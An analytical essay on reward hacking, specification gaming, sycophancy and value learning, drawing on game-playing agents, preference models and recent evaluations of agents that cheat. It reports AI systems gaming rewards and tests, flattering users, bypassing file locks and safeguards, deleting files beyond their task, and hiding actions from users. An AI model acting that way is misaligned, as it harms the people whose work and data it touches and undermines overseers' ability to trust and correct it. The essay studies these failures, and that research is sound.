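# What Reward Hacking and Specification Failures Reveal About the Structure of Human Values

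## What are reward hacking, sycophancy and value learning?

Reward hacking happens when an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In the standard example, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing quickly, ideally ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The program found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race. Its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

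Similar failures have appeared ever since, including in chatbots that flatter their users. Some researchers read these failures as evidence about human values. They suggest that what people want may be impossible to write down because it is vague, changes with the situation, or conflicts with itself. Others think the failures are bad engineering and reveal nothing about human values.

### Rewards and proxies

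The CoastRunners program learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The designer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour in training. The system tries things, and training makes whatever led to a higher total score more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. Training gives the robot no information about what a tidy kitchen is for. If the reward depends on how little clutter is visible, a robot that shoves everything under the table earns as much as one that puts everything away.

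Visible clutter is a proxy here, meaning a measurable stand-in for what people want. Designers have decent reasons for using proxies. In the dungeon game NetHack, the real goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Programs succeed so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for that alone, so researchers usually train them on the game's score, which also counts monsters killed and gold collected. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring programs stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters over and over. Another reason to use proxies is that some goals, such as a suitably polite tone, are easy to notice but very hard to define.

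The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, and its popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, while writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control.

There is more than one way for this to happen. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four, of which two are enough for now. Suppose a basketball team picks its players by height alone. Height and skill go together only loosely, so the tallest candidates will usually not be the best ones, and the team gets less than it hoped for. That is the mild version. In the more serious version, hard optimisation pushes the system out of the range where proxy and goal were ever connected. CoastRunners looks like a case of this. Among ordinary players, who are all trying to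 win, points and progress presumably rise together, and none of them spends the whole game in a lagoon. The score may have been a perfectly reasonable measure until something started maximising it. (Theorists have also proved results about when proxies must fail.)

Specification failure is a broader term for any case in which following the stated goal to the letter leads to something other than what was intended. The term also applies outside computing, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and his food turned to gold too.

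### Learning the reward from people

If nobody can write a good reward function by hand, maybe a program can learn one from people's judgments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues tried this with simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people two clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also say that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. A neural network learned to score clips in a way that predicted these answers, while the robot or game-playing program trained to maximise the score. This kind of network is called a preference model or reward model. With about an hour of human judgments, the team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which they did not know how to write a reward function for.

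The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(a) for the score of output a. The model assumes that the chance of a person preferring a to b is

exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

and dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(a)) turns this into

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If *a* scores one point more than *b*, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick *a* 73% of the time. With no gap the prediction is 50%, and with a gap of two points it is 88%. Training starts with the choices people made and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. Chess ratings work much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win.

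The formula makes some assumptions that matter for any argument about values. Only differences between scores count, so adding ten points to every output's score changes nothing. A high score therefore means that an output is better than the alternatives, but it may still be bad. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer in a pair need not be correct, and sometimes both are wrong.

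The scores also have to lie on a single line. If a beats b by one point and b beats c by one point, then a beats c by two, and the model predicts 88% for that pair whatever people would say. If raters prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, each by 73 to 27, the formula fits best when all three have the same score. It then predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong each time. When someone in the 2017 experiment said that two clips were impossible to compare, the researchers left that answer out of the data. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, to allow for mistakes. These choices are sensible for training a robot, but they mean that any contradictions or incomparable options in people's preferences mostly disappear before training starts.

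Developers later applied the same recipe to language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They start with a model that can follow instructions, collect people's comparisons of its answers, fit a preference model to those comparisons, and train the language model to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

The learned score is still a proxy. In an early robot experiment retold by Dharna and colleagues, people judged from a single camera angle whether a mechanical hand had grasped an object. The hand moved between the camera and the object, so that it only looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Overoptimisation is the slower form of the problem, in which the score keeps rising while the thing it stood for gets worse. Lambert describes chatbots that drift towards long, confident answers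 that score well but help no more than before. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, because an overoptimised model really has become better at getting a high score. Developers usually limit the damage by adding a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with, but Lambert doubts that this kind of training can ever be rid of the problem.

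### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what the facts or good advice support. Early work on language models mostly used the term more narrowly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who defined it as a tendency to match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. That definition covers a chatbot that gives up a correct answer because the user pushed back, but it doesn't obviously cover one that calls a business plan bold without mentioning a major flaw, since nothing that chatbot wrote was false.

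The definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) includes the second chatbot. It counts affirming a user's beliefs, preferences or self-image as sycophancy when this gets in the way of independent judgment or a correction the user needed. Warmth alone doesn't count, and neither does agreeing with someone who is right. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes substantive sycophancy, where the model defers on the content, from social sycophancy, which includes behaviors such as excessive praise and indirectness. Researchers broadly agree that the substantive kind is bad. Whether the social kind is bad depends on the context, so measuring it requires first deciding when praise is warranted.

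Whether sycophancy counts as reward hacking depends on how the terms are used. Many researchers treat "specification gaming" as another name for reward hacking, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what happens in training and "specification gaming" for what a finished model does in use, and counts sycophancy as the latter. The two are connected, since preference data that favours supportive answers over accurate ones can train a model to flatter. Flattery can go absurdly far, as in Lambert's example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which, after an update in April 2025, validated a user who claimed to be a god. But sycophancy differs from the boat example in an important way. Nobody at OpenAI wanted a boat that went in circles, while mild flattery often pleases the person who receives it, and their thumbs-up may be entirely sincere.

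### What should a value learner learn?

Value learning is the attempt to have AI systems learn what matters to people, so that nobody has to spell it out in advance. (In reinforcement learning, "value" also has a technical sense, an estimate of future reward.) It needs a value-learning target, which is what the system is meant to learn and serve. The target could be people's choices, their stated preferences, their considered judgments, social norms, or something else. The field has often left it vague. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a substitute.

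*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets for alignment: instructions, intentions, preferences revealed by behaviour, the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed, interests, and values. A rougher division into four is enough to interpret the failures: what people choose, what they say they want, what they would endorse on reflection, and what is actually good.

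What people choose can easily differ from what they say they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gave young adults one minute to scroll through a mock social media feed of eight posts, and recorded what they engaged with. It also asked them to divide ten coins among kinds of content according to what they wanted to see. The researchers counted a gap whenever someone engaged with low-quality news but had given that category one coin or none. These measurements alone can't settle whether the scrolling or the coins better reflect what people really want. People may want what they engage with and divide the coins according to what they would like to be seen wanting, or they may want what they gave coins to and scroll out of bad habit.

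Using people's choices as the target has other problems. Gabriel notes that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, so we cannot identify the right one from observation alone. People also choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. Someone who has had few opportunities may learn to want little, and a system that serves those wants will help keep their opportunities few.

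A considered judgment is what a person would endorse after learning the relevant facts and reflecting on them. In the news example, this might be what the participants would want from a feed once they had learned which posts were misleading and noticed how they felt an hour later. Nobody can record this directly, so a designer has to correct the preferences people actually show, which requires deciding what counts as a correction. Gabriel, following David Hume, adds that a rational, well-informed person can still want terrible things.

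The remaining option is what is in fact good, for the person or for everyone affected. Some philosophers think this is whatever people would endorse under ideal reflection, while others think that even careful reflection can get it wrong. In either case, as Gabriel points out, an AI system can only be aligned with somebody's beliefs about value. So even a designer who aims at the good has to use people's choices, statements or judgments as evidence of it.

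A rating in a preference dataset doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. The rater is choosing, but usually on behalf of a later reader, so the rating is partly a statement about which answer is better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence about values but a poor final target. If that is right, preferences are also a proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to them too.

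### Three claims about values, and a rival

People who think the failures reveal something about human values make at least one of three claims.

One is that values are underspecified, meaning that what people have said or shown does not settle what they want. The answer may exist without anyone having stated it, as when OpenAI's researchers knew they wanted the boat to finish the race but assumed the score would reflect that. Or there may be no answer yet. Someone who has never thought about how frank a chatbot should be about their novel may have no view for a system to discover.

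Values also depend on context, changing with who acts, their role, what they have permission to do, or which alternatives they have. The same warm reply might be right for someone grieving and wrong for someone about to put their savings into a restaurant. Lambert notes that even the way an interface displays the options can influence what people prefer.

The last is that values conflict with each other. A person may want the same answer to be both honest and comforting. Some of their values may also be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for weighing them. A single score then misrepresents those values, no matter how much data goes into it.

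The rival claim is that the failures reveal only engineering faults, and CoastRunners fits it very well. Dharna and colleagues think the program would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been arranged slightly differently or there had been no lagoon. OpenAI also drew an engineering lesson, and suggested letting the program imitate human players or adding a little human feedback. Smart and colleagues cite work by Raji and Dobbe arguing that harms from AI are by-products of basic design decisions. More generally, observers can call the circling a failure only if they already know what the designers wanted. Everyone who hears the story does know, so it is hard to see how such a clear case could show that human wants are obscure.

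A recent experiment mostly supports this. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a small text version of a boat race without telling them the goal. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single reward tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, so the layout alone was enough for a capable model to work out the intention. A sibling model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored −9 on a hidden measure of real progress. Instructions to complete laps raised its score to 22, still well short of the 48 that the Thinking model reached without instructions. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear instructions are not the main problem. That seems right, but the term "reward hacking" may overstate some of this behavior. GPT-5-mini collected less of the visible reward than the Thinking model, 9 against 24, so it seems to have been at least partly just playing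 badly.

If the engineering claim is true in general, better-built systems should stop failing even if people don't change. This is easy to believe for boats but harder for sycophancy, because a flawless preference model fitted to the choices of people who enjoy flattery would score flattery highly.

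## Does a gamed reward reveal anything about values, or only a careless instruction?

Researchers can test whether a particular failure comes from the engineering or from people's values by changing one thing, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the failure goes away. The failure has at least five possible causes, and each leads to a different prediction.

- A bug in the environment. The failure should go away once someone fixes the bug, even if the reward stays the same.
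- A poor proxy or a vague instruction. The failure should go away once the designers write a better one, and they should be able to do that without deciding anything new about what they want.
- A rater's mistake. Raters should change their answers when they get a better view, more time or a fact they were missing.
- A system that can tell what people want and does something else. Different training should help more than clearer wording, and the system may describe the intention correctly if someone asks.
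- A real feature of human values. The failure should survive all these repairs, because informed people with plenty of time still disagree, or want different things in different situations, or can't choose.

Several of these can apply to the same case. The last is the hardest to establish because a failure that nobody has managed to fix may just be a difficult engineering problem.

### Flawed rewards and leaky environments

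Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking into two categories. In the first, the reward is flawed. The system stays within the rules, but the rules give points for the wrong thing, as they did in CoastRunners. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment has gaps, such as glitches or missing limits. Designers usually fix a flawed reward by changing what earns points, and fix a gap in the environment by repairing the glitch or adding the limit.

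In one example, two teams of programs learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of walls, ramps and boxes. The first version had no edges, so the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the play area. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and surf it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

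The researchers fixed the running-away trick by changing both the environment and the reward, and Dharna and colleagues accept that the line between their categories is fuzzy. That fuzziness matters to someone deciding what to fix, but it matters much less for the question about values, because both categories describe engineering problems and the researchers wanted the same game of hide-and-seek before and after the repair.

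An even clearer example is a program that learned to play Pokémon Red. The game's own rewards, such as badges for beating gym leaders, can be tens of thousands of actions apart, so the developer, Whidden, added a reward for novelty to get the program exploring. The program kept a store of shrunken screenshots. At each step it compared the current screen with the stored ones, and if none was close enough to count as a match, it earned a reward and added the new screen to the store. Write d for the difference between the current screen and the most similar stored one, and t for a threshold. The program earned a reward whenever

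d > t.

This worked at first, and the program soon left the starting room. Then it got stuck in a part of the first town with moving water, flowers and people walking around. The animations kept combining into screens that weren't in the store, so staying there earned more reward than walking to the next town. After Whidden raised the threshold, the animations stopped earning rewards, and the program explored the rest of the map.

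An example shows why this worked. Suppose the animations change a screen by at most 5 units, while walking somewhere new changes it by at least 20. A threshold of 3 counts both as new, but any threshold between 5 and 20 counts only new places. Finding such a number takes some trial and error but no reflection on what exploration is for.

This case shows almost nothing about human values. Whidden wanted the program to see the rest of the map, and could tell from where it had stopped that something was wrong. That wish was never in doubt, even if "novelty" turned out to be vaguer than Whidden had realised, since a fresh pattern of waves is new in a sense. Any vagueness was in the word or the measurement. Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap needed a reward for novelty, random animations, and a program that saw raw pixels, all together, and none of these is a human preference. They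 expect such traps to become harder to diagnose as tasks get more complicated, but a wish can be definite even when it's hard to find out why a program isn't fulfilling it.

Calling all of this careless is a bit unfair, though. According to Dharna and colleagues, most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions, and new ones should remain untrusted even after extensive testing. A designer can know exactly what they want and still fail to foresee the flowers, because the loophole depends on how the game draws water and how the program stores screens. Repeated mistakes by careful people therefore don't show that what they want has no exact form. A long record of loopholes is good evidence that environments are complicated, but it would be evidence about values only if the designers, on seeing the loophole, were unsure whether they minded it.

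### When the system can describe the intention

Unlike the Pokémon program, which could not infer what Whidden wanted, current language models often seem able to infer at least some of what their users want, which makes their failures harder to blame on the instructions. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 whether its hacks matched what the user had intended, and o3 answered that they did not. If a model can state the intention, it must have been able to work it out from the task and from what it had learned about people.

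An answer like this is weaker evidence than it looks, because asking whether a shortcut was what the user wanted suggests that it wasn't. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also got less clear answers when it asked models about their own behaviour. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) covers tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. Each task has a defined scope and rules, and cheating means going outside them to reach the goal, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for the answer. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

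The models called their cheating wrong less than half the time when AISI asked them about it. They often acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, and AISI thinks this answer may sometimes reflect a genuine misunderstanding.

This casts doubt on the claim that models reliably know what people want, but it does little to undermine the claim that people's wishes are knowable, because AISI had set rules for each task. A correct answer from a model shows that the intention could be worked out, while a wrong one may show only that this model failed to do so or that its training discouraged admitting fault. AISI also found runs in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether a step would be cheating, then took the step anyway. In those runs, the model may well have been able to tell what people wanted and done something else.

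Sometimes the instruction is to blame. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model played chess against a strong program. The prompt described the game as a test of "your ability" to play chess, and only a win scored. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never disclosed the engine in its final output. Hoang then replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", without prohibiting the engine. Astra used it in one game out of ten, won that game and lost the other nine. Hoang had tried 41 versions of the prompt to find a few that worked, but these ten games were not part of that search, so the result is unlikely to come only from picking a lucky version.

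Hoang concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking one, and that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count those tools as part of its ability. Brendan Long replied in a comment on the post that an experimenter can keep trying phrasings until one works, whereas someone relying on an AI system has to know beforehand that it will do what they meant. Both seem right, since the original wording was ambiguous and a system that depends so heavily on wording is dangerous. But what the experimenter wanted was clear enough for Hoang to recognise a good prompt when one turned up, so only the prompt was ambiguous.

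Better instructions seem to prevent much reward hacking, but not all of it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts and audited each of the 1,518 runs. The cheating rate was 33.0% with the ordinary prompt and as low as 8.5% with anti-cheating instructions, a drop of about three quarters. The strictest prompt listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Some of the drop may be due to that threat rather than to clearer wording, so vague wording probably explains somewhat less than three quarters of the cheating. The rest is hard to blame on wording, since eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt and the warnings led four models to cheat more.

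### Same wishes, different models

Another way to test whether human values are responsible for a gamed reward is to hold them constant and change the model. Dharna and colleagues describe a small example in which OpenAI trained a Minecraft program that had first learned to play by imitating people. Because of a glitch, clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment made an item appear without anyone crafting it, and the reward function counted this as obtaining the item. The program learned to do this, and then couldn't make better tools because the items were useless. When the researchers started instead from a version trained only on the first few minutes of human games, the problem didn't occur, even though the glitch was still there and they wanted the same thing. They suspected that this version had a stronger tendency to gather materials and craft tools properly.

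Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) allows a similar comparison across 20 recent models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, gives agents ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent assigned to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

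| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The people who wrote these tasks wanted the same thing from Astra as from Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a gap of nearly 80 to 1 has to come from the models, and training is the most likely source. The Gemini rows show that two models from the same company can also differ widely. The margins of error are too wide for small differences to mean much (Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%), but they can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. In AISI's own tests, more capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than others, and AISI also concluded that training techniques have a substantial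 effect.

There is a gap in this argument. Comparing models can only explain why they differ. If every pupil in a class takes the same badly written exam, the differences in their marks still come from the pupils, and the marks alone won't reveal that the exam was bad. In the same way, a feature of human values that made every model fail a little would raise all 20 scores and have no effect on the spread. Here the gap is small, because the best model cheats in under 1% of runs, and a cause that added equally to every score couldn't have added more than that. (This assumes that models behave the same way outside the test. Dharna and colleagues warn that a model which recognises an evaluation may not.)

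### The cases where people already agree

People who think AI failures do reveal something about values can reasonably reply that Gray Swan can count cheating only where somebody can tell whether the agent cheated. If sensible people were evenly split over a scenario, it would make a poor test item, and a benchmark designer would have good reason to rewrite it or leave it out. The scenarios that remain are mostly ones where people agree, so they are weak evidence that human wishes are clear in general.

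Dharna and colleagues also tell the story of Libratus, a poker program that would sometimes bet around $10,000 when there was only $100 or $200 in the pot. Good players had long associated such bets with bad play, but Libratus won, and many professionals have since adopted the idea. The hide-and-seek agents' trick of surfing on a box is at least as inventive. It counts as an exploit because the researchers wanted strategies that a person might try. If they had been looking for bugs in their simulator, they would have been delighted. So the difference between a brilliant move and a hack partly depends on what people wanted. In the famous anecdotes, everyone knows what that was, since a story works much less well as a warning if half the audience thinks the program did well.

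People also agree more easily that something went wrong than on what would have been right. Nearly everyone would object to an agent deleting a file that another team was using. But colleagues could easily disagree about whether it should have deleted its own team's older files, asked the other team and waited, or stopped with the storage still full, and their answers might depend on how urgent the job was. An agent could do any of the three without cheating, so even from a cheating rate of zero we couldn't tell whether people have a settled view about which is best.

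The reply is correct about the limits of the benchmarks, but it isn't evidence that values are vague or conflicting. If a survey leaves out the hard cases, we don't know how they would have turned out. Someone who wants to learn about values from AI failures has to find cases where people disagree and show that the disagreement is related to the failure.

### What the evidence has to show

The first requirement is that the failure persists after someone has fixed the obvious bugs, improved the proxy and clarified the instructions. The model should also reliably do what people want when they agree about it. GPT-6.2 Astra would be a better subject than Gemini 3.8 Flash, because a model that cheats in most runs of easy cases will probably fail in hard ones for the same reasons.

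The second requirement is to show the people whose wishes count what the system did, give them the relevant facts and enough time, and ask for their considered judgment of what it should have done instead. If their answers converge, they had a shared wish that somebody failed to state or measure. If they still disagree, can't rank the options, or give different answers in different situations and stand by all of them, a claim about values has something to explain.

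The disagreement must also be about whatever went wrong. Pokémon players disagree about which Pokémon to start with, but that disagreement didn't cause Whidden's program to stay beside the flowers. A chatbot that praises a weak novel is more likely to reveal something about values. The novelist might learn about every weakness, think it over for a week, and still be unsure whether they would rather have been told.

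## How much of what people want do they leave unsaid?

Whidden, who trained the Pokémon program, and the undecided novelist both failed to tell an AI system everything they wanted. If asked, Whidden could have said immediately that the program shouldn't stare at flowers. The novelist still can't say what they want after a week. "Underspecified" describes both cases, but more careful instructions would help only Whidden.

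### Three kinds of gap

One way to separate the gaps is to look at when the person can answer a question about what they want.

- Unstated wishes. The person can answer as soon as someone describes the case, and simply never mentioned it.
- Wishes recognised on sight. A description isn't enough, and the person may even give the wrong answer to it, but they know once they see the result.
- Unsettled wishes. The person has seen the result, knows the relevant facts and has had time to think, and there is still no answer. Nothing they have said, done or thought settles it yet.

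This test is imperfect because people sometimes form a preference while answering, and someone who can't answer today might be able to given another week.

The war game StarCraft II provides a good example of an unstated wish. In a benchmark that Dharna and colleagues describe, a separate learning agent controls each unit in a small army. The designers rewarded the agents for reducing enemy units' hit points or shields. Some enemies have shields that grow back, so the agents learned to leave these enemies alive, let their shields recover, and then damage the shields again.

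The arithmetic shows why. Suppose an enemy has H hit points and S shield points, and the agents let its shield regrow fully k times before killing it. The total reward is

H + S + kS.

If an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, killing it quickly earns a reward of 150. Letting the shield regrow four times and destroying it each time raises the total to 350, and the agent can keep collecting reward only while the enemy is alive. The designers would presumably have objected immediately if someone had described this plan to them. The rule they left out is something like "damage to a regrown shield earns nothing".

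The agents also found a way to avoid fighting altogether. If they ran outside the area where the training software controlled them, StarCraft's built-in computer player took over their army and played fairly well. Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that the team thought training was going well because the rewards were rising, until they looked at what the agents were doing. Dharna and colleagues place this after the shield repair, but Foerster dates it to the first experiments without intermediate rewards. The team changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer step in. In effect, they added a rule that the agents had to do the fighting themselves, which hardly anyone would think to tell a human player.

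The 2021 NetHack competition is closer to a case where people recognise what they want when they see it, although the organisers did state the real goal, which was to win the game. They ranked programs first by how often they won, then by median score, then by mean score (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). No program came close to winning, so score decided the ranking. The organisers knew that a higher score didn't always mean more progress, since some expert players try to win with the lowest score they can. But they thought a high score generally went with good play, which was reasonable. Games won by people average 6.98 million points, while the best program's median was 5,300.

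The organisers had chosen the median score as a tie-breaker and would have called it acceptable if asked before the contest. Every program had to play all of the game's character types, including weak ones such as the Tourist, so teams had a strong incentive to improve their worst games. Some teams deliberately kept their programs on the top levels, away from dangerous monsters, which probably helps explain why so many characters starved. Some programs ended a game early once they had reached a certain score. Afterwards, the organisers suggested that a future contest might track achievements instead of scores.

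An agent can understand a wish and still have a reason to ignore it. The NetHack competitors knew that the point of the game is to fetch the amulet, but the score decided who got the $20,000 in prize money. The top three programs overall were hand-coded, and Hambro and colleagues describe keeping a program near the top of the dungeon as intentional. This is easy to miss in Dharna and colleagues' account, which describes agents that learned to camp on the early levels and so makes the problem sound like a lack of common sense in machines.

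### Why the repairs don't end

Tracking achievements would make getting further in the game part of the NetHack specification. Someone would then have to decide which achievements count and whether a program that dives deep and dies at once should beat one that survives for hours near the surface. The new metric is also a proxy, and a team could look for the achievements that are easiest to collect.

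A later NetHack experiment, which Dharna and colleagues also describe, shows how a specification can look complete until a better agent is trained on it. The task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives on one of levels 4 to 9, and the reward function checked whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent that succeeded 40% of the time, which was unprecedented, and then found that it never went down to the Oracle's level. It stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mold it had killed, which made its character hallucinate. During a hallucination, the monsters on the screen keep changing their appearance at random, and often one eventually looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms trained on the same task had not found this trick, and the researchers suspect that their agent did because it was better at exploring.

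Repairing a specification rules out only the tricks someone has thought of, and a better search may find more. When an agent optimises hard, a single omission may ruin the result.

As with the Pokémon program, the wish is clear. "Find the Oracle" is a good instruction for a person, but the reward function checks for a symbol on the screen, and there are many ways to get one there.

### Contracts have the same problem

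*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with contracts. A complete contract would set out what each side gets for every action in every possible situation, which is routinely impossible in practice. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

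Contracts leave things out because people can't foresee every situation, drafting more clauses takes time and money, and courts can't check some of the things that matter. Sometimes both sides leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more later. Designers of reward functions face close equivalents of all these problems, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. This puts them somewhere between the people who blame human values and the people who blame bad engineering. A contract that doesn't mention rotten peas doesn't show that the buyer had mixed feelings about them or that the lawyer was incompetent.

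Contracts leave gaps, but they work because courts and custom fill them. Someone whose contract pays only for carrying boxes across a room will still walk around a vase in the way. They could lose money or their job for breaking it, and they would probably feel bad about it. Lawyers call an unwritten rule, such as not breaking the vase, an implied term. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes will ignore the vase.

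Custom gives different answers in different situations. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think many cases like this have no easy answer. They therefore want AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count that condemnation against an action, rather than systems with a fixed set of norms built in by designers.

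Language models can now do a lot of the predicting, but getting an agent to give the prediction enough weight is harder, since it doesn't pay damages or worry about finding its next job. An agent also has to fill the gap by itself during a task, while courts rule after the event and hear from both sides.

In practice, developers write many of the implied terms. The programmer Simon Willison quotes some of the default rules for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They allow it to delete local files within the "project scope", meaning the repository (the project's folder of code) where the session started. They don't allow it to go into other repositories or irreversibly destroy files that already existed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. In the company's tests, it caught more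 dangerous commands than manual review did. These defaults supply some of the terms that custom otherwise would, but a single company wrote them, and presumably few users have read them.

### Agents that do too much

Current agents often fail by doing more than anyone asked. In one example from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a piece of software), and the agent moved on to the remote branches, which are the copies on a server.

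Complaints like this are common. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from public sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, and labels 1,566 of them (43.4%) as overeagerness. The reports are unverified, a language model sorted them, and one report can carry several labels. The collection can't be used to estimate how often agents overreach, because people rarely post about sessions that went fine. Of the complaints, 40.7% were rated as negligible harm and 3.4% as severe.

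The 43.4% is also a poor estimate of how many failures come from unspoken wishes. The collection's companion post, which has the same title, uses "over-eagerness" for agents that override permissions or safeguards to finish a task. Such agents ignore a limit that someone has already set. It attributes this to training, in which finishing the task earned more reward on balance than respecting the safeguard and leaving the task undone. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller collection of 44 cases, all clearly against the user's intention. Of these, 25 involve deception as well as overreach, and agents have little reason to hide something they believe the user wanted.

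An experiment can test whether an agent oversteps because nobody stated a rule or because it ignores the rule. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had another AI model continue each one in the role of the user. In one scenario, the agent needed to change a file that was locked against editing. Three models got around the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, though they may have innocently mistaken it for a fault. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against editing or unlocking such files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, so they had only needed to be told. Kimi K3 still got around the lock in 13 sessions.

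In another scenario, the simulated user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow, and never requested a change. The agents still edited files in 6 to 31 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model. A person who checked ten of the verdicts disagreed with three of them. In all three, the agent had changed only comments or documents, which the checker hadn't counted as a real edit. Lim and Neo attribute this to the checker misreading the rules, which is fair, but it also suggests that people who agree that a question isn't an order can still disagree about which changes count as edits. Most users have probably never thought about which changes they would count.

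### "Clean up this folder"

A single everyday instruction can contain all three gaps. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were junk, and two, a readme and some notes, belonged to a project. The fifth, .env.old, looked like junk but held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted it.

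The owner never said to keep the passwords, but would have as soon as anybody asked. Stating such wishes in advance helps, though how much depends on the task. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 hand-picked tasks in two versions, with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to touch. Removing the statement raised the share of runs in which the agent overreached from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a larger set of tasks, where several other things also varied at random, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

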